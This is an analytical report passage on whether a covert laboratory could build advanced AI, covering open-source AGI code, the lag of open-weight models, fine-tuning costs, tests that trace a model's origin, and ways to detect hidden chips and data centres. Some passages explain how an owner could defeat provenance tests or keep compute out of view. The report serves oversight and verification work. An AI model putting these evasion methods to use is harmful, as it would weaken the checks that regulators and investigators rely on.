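Mind.Forth stores words in a lexicon and connects the concepts behind them with links that Murray called associative tags. In *The AI Mind FAQ*, he rejects an ordinary database because keeping a concept unified over time and connecting it to others would be hard. When someone types "cats eat fish", the program links cats to eating and eating to fish, and it can later follow such links to form its own sentences. It handles subject-verb-object sentences, can learn new things, and connects recent inputs with older ones.

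Murray worked from the top down. He asked what mechanism could turn a brain's inputs into its outputs, wrote a program based on his answer, and left other problems, such as controlling a robot's motors, for later. He believed this solved the core of AI. But the design doesn't give the program the vast background knowledge a person uses to judge whether a sentence about cats and fish makes sense.

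A laboratory that took the code would therefore have to supply almost all the intelligence itself. There is no record of state funding for Mind.Forth, and the FAQ lists only two academic citations, from 1998 and 2004.

### OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog is a far more serious piece of engineering. Its code came from the Novamente Cognition Engine, a private system that Ben Goertzel and his colleagues partly published in 2008. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenCog's history and successor.

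The core of OpenCog is the Atomspace, which stores knowledge as a network. Its links can join any number of points, rather than only two as in an ordinary network, and can also point to other links. The system can therefore store a statement about a statement, such as "Anna doubts that Tom is a cat".

Several programs work on this network. One, Probabilistic Logic Networks, draws conclusions from uncertain facts. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Tom is a cat, and that 80% of cats and 30% of other animals eat fish. With no other information about Tom, the probability that he eats fish is:

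0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

The program also attaches a measure of confidence to each conclusion. Another program, MOSES, searches for short programs that perform a given task. It generates many candidates, scores them, and makes new variants of the best ones. A third program uses ideas from economics to divide computing time among the parts of the network.

Goertzel hopes these methods will help one another. When logical reasoning gets stuck, for example, the system could pass the problem to the program search. He calls this "cognitive synergy". The case for OpenCog as a route to AGI depends heavily on it, because none of the methods is close to general intelligence by itself.

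The practical results have been modest. Goertzel and colleagues credit Novamente with "some limited practical deployments", mainly in language processing and signal analysis. OpenCog then proved hard to use and scale up. When two developers connected it to the neural-network library Torch, OpenCog ran much more slowly than the neural networks.

Around 2020, these problems led several developers to consider rebuilding the system almost from scratch. The result is Hyperon, which has its own programming language, MeTTa. A MeTTa program can search the Atomspace for patterns. If the network contains "Sam is a frog", "Tom is a cat" and "Sophia is a robot", a search for "$x is a robot" finds Sophia.

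MeTTa programs are part of the Atomspace, so they can rewrite their own code. This might appeal to a secret project, but a program that can change itself still needs a way to test which changes make it smarter.

The Hong Kong government has openly funded OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Hong Kong Polytechnic University has also supported it. Huawei and Cisco have reportedly used it too, though a company can use a knowledge network without trying to build AGI.

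Goertzel is very optimistic about Hyperon. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (2026), he wrote that human-level AGI could arrive in 12 to 18 months, or might take 36 to 48. He argued that bigger language models were bringing diminishing returns, with ten times the training compute producing only about a twofold improvement on tests. He would keep language models as one component, but he thinks AGI also needs lasting memory, reasoning that can inspect its own steps, and a flexible way to divide attention among goals. His team's OmegaClaw already adds Hyperon's memory and symbolic reasoning to a language-model agent.

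Goertzel was looking for partners and investors at the time, which gave him a reason to sound confident, but he acknowledged that his team was still building the full architecture. A reader replied that coding agents already do some of what he wants, because they write out their reasoning as programs, run them and fix the mistakes. The claim of diminishing returns also became less plausible a few months later, when Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as described in the previous section. Goertzel could fairly answer that mathematics is only one part of general intelligence.

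If he is right, a secret laboratory could take the incomplete Hyperon system and finish it, though probably without the people who know it best. Much of the finished system's ability would have to come from the laboratory's own work or from a language model connected to Hyperon.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models are a much better starting point. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with closed models, which people can use but not download. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of ability.

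On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model, 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

A downloaded model also falls a day further behind each day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. A laboratory that relies on downloads has to wait for somebody else's next release or improve the model on its own.

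Several other groups have measured the gap. Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, covers only computer security, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), ran tests in five fields. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, combined 17 benchmarks, or standard tests.

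| Source | Open-weight models | Tests | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General index | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests non-public | 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Computer security | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Computer security | 6–7 |
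| *How far behind are open models?* | Leading open models | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Leading open models | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

Open-weight models tend to look better on public tests than on private ones. Developers can choose which public results to advertise, and the training data may include the test questions. On the tests DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

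The scores vary a lot by test. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97% on competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test that involved rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and the LessWrong post found a similar difference between public and private tests.

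Moonshot's Kimi K3 is similarly uneven. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights were released, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models on security tasks.

A hidden AGI project would need its model to do unfamiliar work that nobody has turned into a public test, so the larger estimates, of around eight months, are probably the better guide to how useful a downloaded model would be to it.

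It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that the gap on security tasks had narrowed from the 6–10 months seen for most of 2025, but the LessWrong post found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can finish. It estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind and that closed models' task lengths double every 5.5 months. By the formula in the previous section, the best closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). But open models' task lengths were doubling faster, every 3.9 months.

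These figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the companies' internal models are three months ahead of their public ones, someone who downloads an open-weight model starts roughly six months to a year behind the internal models.

### What a download saves

The main benefit of a download is that somebody else has already paid for the training. A standard formula estimates how much:

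*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

"Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes one such model, with 1.04 trillion parameters in total. Each layer has 384 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them plus one that all tokens share, so about 32 billion parameters are active for any one token.

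Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so:

*C* ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The report's more exact count of 32.6 billion active parameters barely changes the result. Epoch AI estimates that a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Suppose a secret laboratory downloads Kimi K2 and fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens, which is still a lot of text. The number of active parameters stays the same, so the compute needed falls in proportion to the tokens, to about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/1,550 of the original training. At the chip speed assumed in the first section, 256 H100s could do the fine-tuning in about five hours, while repeating the original training would take them about 11 months.

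The laboratory would still need enough chips to hold the model. In Moonshot's setup, the parameters and the running totals of their adjustments took up about six terabytes of memory, spread over groups of 256 chips. Fine-tuning methods such as LoRA need much less memory.

The formula covers only the main training run, not failed experiments, data preparation, or most of the work that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Someone who downloads the models can skip all of this too, because Moonshot published both the basic model and the finished one.

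### What a download leaves out

Weights contain the results of training but not the means to repeat it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Some developers outside that sample have released more, including a Swiss public consortium that published its national model's weights, data and training code.

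Developers publish many of their methods, and a hidden project can read them. For example, Moonshot's researchers had a language model rewrite training text in different styles so that Kimi K2 could learn more from a limited supply of good text. In one experiment, a model trained ten times on the original text scored 23.8% on a test of factual knowledge, while a model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions scored 28.9%.

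Other parts of the work are harder to copy from a description. To teach Kimi K2 to act as an agent, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. It created thousands of simulated agents, gave them tasks, and kept only the successful attempts as training examples. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. For software tasks, Moonshot ran the model's code on a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once.

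A laboratory could do more reinforcement learning on the downloaded model without repeating the main training. This is probably its best chance of improving the model cheaply, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Much of what an educated adult does is harder to check.

A hidden project also has no public users whose feedback it could train on. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. Open-weight developers have less of this feedback.

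Passing the best closed models would probably also require a new large-scale training run. Epoch AI estimates that two models from 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, took 6.6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, though it calls both figures speculative. They are about 22 and 170 times the estimate for Kimi K2. Training on that scale would require a very large number of chips.

A hidden project would also need skilled people. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how a newly formed team trained a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, in three months. The team processed web pages, documents and code in more than 30 stages and went through over 130 versions of its training software. Such a run takes hundreds of thousands of chip-hours in full, and most projects can afford only one.

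The team first ran two shorter trials and used AI agents to trace problems. One fault that appeared in the training measurements came from a software change that interacted badly with other settings, and no single group within the team had all the evidence. After many corrections, the average score on 22 benchmarks, measured at the same point in training, rose from 47.8 in the first trial to 56.8 in the main run.

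The team was new, yet it trained a model competitive for its size in only three months, which is encouraging for a hidden project. But by the formula above, the run took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fourteenth as much as Kimi K2. A larger model would need far more chips, and mistakes would waste more computing time.

### Whether better algorithms could close the gap cheaply

The usual objection is that a clever laboratory would not need so much computing power. If a small secret team discovered a better way to train models, or wrote agent software that got much more out of existing ones, it could overtake companies with a hundred times its resources.

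There is some good evidence that public code and weights could take a hidden project far. Kimi K2 Thinking, whose weights are public, scored 145.6 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025. Grok 4 had scored 147.4 four months earlier, with about 120 times Kimi K2 Thinking's estimated training compute. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 with five times Kimi K2 Thinking's compute.

These comparisons are less impressive than they look. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative and could be badly wrong. Later developers can also learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the answers of the leaders' models, which American agencies accuse Moonshot and others of doing. This makes catching up cheaper, but a project trying to take the lead has nobody ahead of it to copy.

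In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined where past gains in training efficiency came from. According to an earlier estimate, algorithms improved so much between 2012 and 2023 that a developer could get the same training result with about 1/22,000 of the computing power.

The researchers trained small language models, removed or replaced modern improvements, and measured how much more computing the models needed. Most improvements individually reduced the computing needed by less than half. Together, all the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with other innovations from the literature, they estimate a total gain of less than a hundredfold for small training runs.

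Much of the rest came from improvements that work better at large scale. The most important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and about 1/29 to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than small developers.

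Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for frontier models are extrapolations. They also studied only the main training run, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Still, their results are evidence against the idea that a small laboratory could overtake the leaders by combining many minor improvements.

A hidden project could still make a single great discovery. If a laboratory could afford a training run the size of Kimi K2's, a new design that was as large an advance as the Transformer might make up for a very large shortage of chips. But such discoveries are rare. The laboratory would also lose much of the benefit of the weights it had downloaded, because weights generally work only in the design that produced them. It would have to train a new model, either from scratch or with the old one as a teacher.

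Two more theoretical papers give the objection mixed support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that much better algorithms might not raise capabilities very far until developers had the computing power to use them. It adds that researchers with a fixed amount of computing power might find ways to make small runs much more effective. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) predicts that smaller developers will catch up in the long run as better hardware and algorithms spread. Secret data and methods inside the leading companies could slow this considerably.

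AI agents can already automate part of the search for better training methods. According to *No Second Run*, most public work on self-improving AI starts from an existing model and tests changes to its later training, where one trial may take only ten H100-hours. A laboratory with a downloaded model could run hundreds of these trials. They would all start from the same base model, though, and companies with better models can run the same kind of search on those.

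Better agent software is the cheapest option because it requires no training. This software includes the programs that let a model use tools, keep notes and check its own work. CAISI used the same agent software and computing limits for all the models in its agent tests, so the gap it found reflects the models themselves. A hidden project could give its model better software and let it work for longer, but the advantage would last only if the companies didn't find similar improvements for their own models.

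*No Second Run* describes a model fine-tuned on only 6 billion tokens, about 1/2,000 as many as in its original training. The model then had the highest average on four agent benchmarks among the models compared, including fully trained models of similar size. But its original training had already included more than 100 billion tokens showing agents at work, so the fine-tuning did not produce these skills by itself.

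On this evidence, a small project might make a downloaded model match the best public ones in a few areas where success is easy to check. Overtaking the companies across the whole range of human abilities would take a major discovery or resources much closer to theirs.

A hidden project could also wait for someone else to build AGI. If a company did so, and open-weight models stayed as far behind the best closed models as they are now, anyone could download a comparable system within about three to ten months. A secret laboratory could then run AGI without having discovered anything itself, but so could anyone else with enough chips.

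## How to tell what a closed system was built from

A hidden laboratory that started from a downloaded model would probably not disclose it, and companies with much less to hide have also kept quiet about doing this. An investigator can still look for signs of the system's model provenance, meaning the earlier models, code or data it came from. With a copy of the weights, they can usually determine its provenance. If they can only ask the system questions, they can get good statistical evidence. If they have no access to the system, they depend on documents and other people's mistakes.

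### Comparing weights

Before training starts, a developer fills a model's matrices with random numbers. Training changes these numbers but leaves traces of the random start, which work like a fingerprint. If two laboratories train the same design on the same text from different random starts, their models may behave alike, but the numbers inside won't match. The numbers will match if one laboratory fine-tunes a copy of the other's model.

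Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, turned this into a test called MDIR. It begins with the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token the model knows. The order of the numbers in these lists is an accident of the random start. MDIR searches for the way of pairing up the positions in two models' lists that makes the tables agree best, then estimates how likely such agreement would be by chance:

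*p* = *d*! × e^(−*T*² ÷ 2)

Here *d* is the number of positions in each list, and *T* measures the agreement, up to a maximum of *d* for a perfect match. The factor *d*! is the number of possible pairings, and it corrects for the fact that the test picks the best one. If the lists have 1,000 positions and *T* is only 200, *p* is still about 1 in 10^6,118, so even a faint resemblance across the whole table practically rules out coincidence.

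On LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting whether models are related, MDIR classified every pair correctly. Four earlier methods found between 37% and 99% of the related pairs when allowed to wrongly match 1% of the unrelated ones. MDIR also worked on models further trained on trillions of tokens, so ordinary fine-tuning would not hide a model's origin.

The owner of a model might deliberately hide its origin by reordering or rotating its internal numbers, which can be done without changing its answers. MDIR can undo simple versions of this scrambling, but Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that it could fail on some combinations of these changes.

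Other tests use a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Rotating a matrix leaves them unchanged, so rotation alone would not defeat these tests. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pattern of singular values stayed similar after fine-tuning, compression and pruning (removing parts of a model).

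### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a simpler weight test led to a public dispute about Huawei. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how much the numbers vary in four kinds of matrix at each layer of a model. They then correlated the resulting four curves with those of other models. A correlation of 1 means that two curves have the same shape, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

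Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most pairs had similarity scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927. The researchers concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means copying parts of a smaller model into a larger one with many experts and then training it further.

Zhang and Goldstein also looked at models whose origins were public. Nvidia's Nemotron had almost the same curves as the Llama model it came from. A Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from an earlier one still resembled it. Their results suggest that even training on 13 trillion tokens, the amount Huawei reported for Pangu, need not erase the signs of a model's origin.

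The accusers' second piece of evidence was a notice in Pangu's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation a day after it appeared. The lab said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). DigiTimes reported that Huawei also said it had followed open-source licensing rules.

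The reply explains the copyright notice fairly well, since a company can reuse another's program code under its licence, keep the notice, and train its own weights from scratch. The point about chips is weaker, because Huawei could have loaded Qwen's weights onto Ascend chips and continued training them.

An anonymous person who claimed to work for Huawei then alleged that the company had used other developers' models to catch up with its rivals, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*. The main accusation came from a GitHub post whose unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, and the analysis later disappeared from the site. But the weights of both models are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation without trusting its author.

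The correlation is the best evidence in the dispute. On LeaFBench, the same method found 99% of related pairs with 1% false positives. But Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 between different models in the Qwen family, close to 0.927. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested the method on a larger collection of more than 110 pairs. Models with a shared base scored high, but the scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series.

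The numbers make it more likely than not that some of Pangu's weights came from Qwen. Several independent weight tests on the two models would do more to settle the question than further statements from either side.

### A false alarm in Seoul

A similar accusation collapsed within three days in January 2026. The head of Sionic AI claimed that Solar Open 100B, from the South Korean company Upstage, came from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. He pointed to a 96.8% similarity between some of the models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale signals inside a model. The accusation was serious because Upstage was competing in a government programme that required teams to train their models from scratch.

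After being accused of plagiarism, Upstage showed its full training record at a public session streamed on YouTube. The accuser apologised the next day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

In Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the company explained its mistake. LayerNorm parameters are mostly positive in many models, and this alone makes them look alike under cosine similarity, the measure it had used. Suppose that two unrelated models each have a long list of such parameters, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their cosine similarity will be about:

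1² ÷ (1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.96

Subtracting the average first reduces the similarity to about zero. The correlations in the Pangu case already subtract the average, so they do not share this flaw. But both cases show that a similarity score means little without scores from many pairs of unrelated models for comparison.

### Asking questions

Investigators who cannot get a model's weights can compare its answers with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave short random prompts to a suspect model, its supposed parent and several unrelated models, and counted how often the suspect model produced the same next token as each of the others. If it agreed with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any unrelated model, they classified it as derived from that parent.

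They tried this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. They warn that it may miss models that have changed a lot since they were copied.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use mistakes instead, much as a teacher might who suspects two pupils of copying. Shared correct answers prove little, but the same odd errors are suspicious. The test has three steps:

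1. Ask the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the options in several different orders.
2. Pick 40 questions on which it firmly prefers the same wrong answer and an unrelated model seldom does.
3. Put these 40 questions to the suspect and count how often it makes the same mistakes.

In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the source on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers treated as unrelated, matched the source on 10.

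| Test | Access needed | Tested on | Related models found | False matches | Changes it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDIR, by Zhang and Goldstein | Weights | LeaFBench | 100% | None | Fine-tuning, trillions of tokens of further training |
| Stemma, by Zhang and colleagues | Answers | 56 models, 770 pairs | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs | Fine-tuning, merging, compression, distillation |
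| Next-token test, by Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | Over 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches | Fine-tuning, less reliably after heavy changes |

The results are not directly comparable because they come from different collections of models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the next-token test on their own collection, it found only 19.4% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, partly because some models received plain text while others received prompts in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods found 81.6%, and Stemma found 89.8%.

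A false-positive rate of 1% becomes a problem when an investigator has no particular parent in mind. Suppose they compare a suspect model with 100 public models, exactly one of which is its parent. Stemma would find the parent 87.8% of the time and would also produce about one false match (99 × 0.01), so only about 47% of matches would be right. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their test as the only basis for an accusation.

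Unusual knowledge can also reveal what a model was built from. Zhang and Goldstein describe a case in which rare questions about oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, helped connect the model Llama3-V to another model, MiniCPM. They also warn that unrelated models often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. A good test question therefore needs an answer that unrelated models are unlikely to give.

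Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a suspect model whose owner had changed its answers to avoid detection, so these results don't show how well the answers-only tests would work against deliberate evasion. A laboratory that knew about Stemma could, for example, train its model to answer the standard multiple-choice questions differently.

### Names, notices and paperwork

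A statistical test is often unnecessary because the developer leaves a clue. On 19 March 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, without mentioning that the model was built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within a day, a developer examining Cursor's network traffic saw the name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", according to VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*. The "kimi-k2p5" part identifies the base model, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning.

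Cursor confirmed the connection. The name alone would have been weak proof, since a company can call a model anything. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to Cursor vice president Lee Robinson, only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model went into the base. Anysphere's own training therefore used about three times as much. Composer 2 shows that a company can do most of the training itself and still depend on starting from somebody else's weights.

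Outsiders have learned of military projects from documents such as the ChatBIT paper and tenders that name DeepSeek, but businesses often publish no such documents. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China concluded in a joint report that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

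Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash makes significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so their spending reveals little about their use of Chinese models, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

Download counts are not much better evidence of what a closed system was built from. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But one download can supply a whole company, and many others may never be used. The House committees learned about Airbnb's and DoorDash's use of Chinese models by asking the companies for documents and briefings.

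Two recommended measures are an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product, and a common standard for recording where models come from. These would help trace the models used by companies that sell to the public or the government, but a covert laboratory would not supply this information.

### Testing a covert system

Tests that rely only on a system's answers are useless if outsiders can't get any. Investigators would then need the weights, which they might get from a defector, a hacker or an inspection.

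A whistleblower might need only a small part of a secret system's model file to provide strong evidence that it came from a public model. MDIR compares one pair of matrices at a time, and the embedding table alone is usually enough to reveal a connection if nobody has scrambled it. A table with 150,000 tokens and 7,000 numbers for each contains about a billion numbers, or about a thousandth of a trillion-parameter model. It takes up roughly two gigabytes and would fit on a memory stick.

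Outsiders would struggle to prove that a secret system was built from open-source AGI code. Copied code can contain recognisable names, comments and mistakes, but only someone who has seen the secret program can look for them, and the laboratory may have deleted them.

A laboratory could also read about OpenCog's Atomspace and write its own version, or use Moonshot's published methods to train a new model from random weights. The new program would share no code with OpenCog, and the new model's weights would not match Kimi's. Even investigators with full access might find no technical proof that the laboratory had used this earlier work, and have to rely on its notes or staff.

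## Whether the chips and large data centres could be hidden

Anyone can download a model in private, but a project that wants to overtake the companies would probably have to train its own. That takes thousands of chips, which somebody has to make and sell, and a building that uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat.

### A training run of 10^27 FLOP

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, works out what it would take to train a model secretly with 10^27 FLOP in about two years. By the rough estimates in the section on public code, that is twice the training compute of Grok 4 and 15 times that of GPT-5. The number of chips comes from a simple division:

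chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed of one chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds available)

An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Parshall assumes that the run achieves 40% of this peak and lasts 740 days, or 6.39 × 10^7 seconds:

10^27 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 6.39 × 10^7) ≈ 19,800 chips

The precision of the numbers makes a big difference. On 16-bit numbers, an H100 is only half as fast, at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Twenty thousand chips would then have to run at about 80% of their peak for the whole two years:

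20,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.8 × 6.39 × 10^7 ≈ 10^27

That would be extraordinary. At 40%, roughly the speed assumed in earlier sections, the run would need about 40,000 chips. But most frontier training runs probably use 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so 20,000 is a reasonable figure for a skilled team.

An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kW, and cooling adds roughly 60%. Twenty thousand chips would draw about 32 MW including cooling, which is about what 26,000 average American homes use. The chips and their cooling equipment would take up at least 5,000 square metres, which is less than a football pitch.

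A site like this would be hard to disguise as part of an ordinary business. Parshall finds only about fifty American industrial sites where an extra 32 MW would make up no more than about a fifth of total power use. They are all in heavily documented industries, such as oil refining and steelmaking.

It would still be tiny by the companies' standards. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could finish the run in 13 days.

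The two-year limit is also generous to a hidden project. Suppose that chips, training methods and budgets improve at a combined rate of *g* per year. A run that has to end on a fixed date gains time by starting earlier, but it is then stuck with older chips and methods. The value of a run that lasts *T* years is proportional to:

*T* × e^(−*gT*)

This is greatest when *T* = 1 ÷ *g*. Parshall considers a world where a treaty has slowed AI, so *g* is about 0.49 and the best length is about two years. At today's much faster rates, *g* is about 2.7 and the best length is only four and a half months.

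No such treaty exists. A hidden project would need about 107,000 H100s and 170 MW of power to perform 10^27 FLOP in four and a half months.

### Counting the chips

One way to look for a hidden project is to count the AI chips that manufacturers have sold and see how many have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI relied mostly on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and spending figures.

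Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google's chips have the computing power of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total computing power of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, 1.12 million went to Chinese customers and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving "on the order of a million". The largest hidden cluster that the count allows would hold all the untraced chips in one place.

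This is a judgement about how useful further tracing would be, and the underlying data are not very precise. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. According to its *Changelog*, the mistake had inflated the category by around a million H100-equivalents. That is as large as the biggest hidden cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten think possible.

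The largest possible hidden cluster is also growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. If about 5% of all chips remain untraceable, the largest possible hidden cluster will exceed two million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

An even bigger weakness is that someone can secretly use chips whose owner is known. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs. One per cent of Google's chips at the end of 2025 could have completed Parshall's training run in about ten months, and the count would not have changed if a government had secretly rented them. The count can therefore help detect a project that secretly owns its chips, but not one that works inside a known cloud company.

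### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have supplied many of the chips that Chinese buyers could not get legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

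The researchers estimated the total in two ways:

- **From the exporters' side:** Indictments and news reports allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of these are in one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. The researchers allowed for false allegations and guessed that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light. This gave about 530,000.
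- **From the buyers' side:** Reporters have found dozens of sellers in China, some with orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time and one with an order of 2,000. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through such sellers. This gave about 700,000.

The two results are close, but both rely on guesses about activity that nobody has seen. Other estimates are similar. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

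Customs records provide separate evidence of possible chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap would be expected if smugglers were sending chips through Malaysia, but it could also arise because customs offices classify the same goods differently.

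With smuggling on this scale, a Chinese project could have obtained 20,000 H100s without appearing in Nvidia's accounts. The smuggled chips would have been enough for more than thirty projects of that size. But investigators can rarely tell who is running the chips, because most of what they know comes from the sellers. The trade isn't especially secret inside China, where selling the chips is legal and shops advertise them online. The buyers are probably ordinary companies that want more computing power.

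A Chinese state project could also use domestic chips, which never cross a border. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. These are much weaker than Nvidia's chips, so their combined computing power would equal that of only 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, a type of fast memory that China has only begun to make in quantity.

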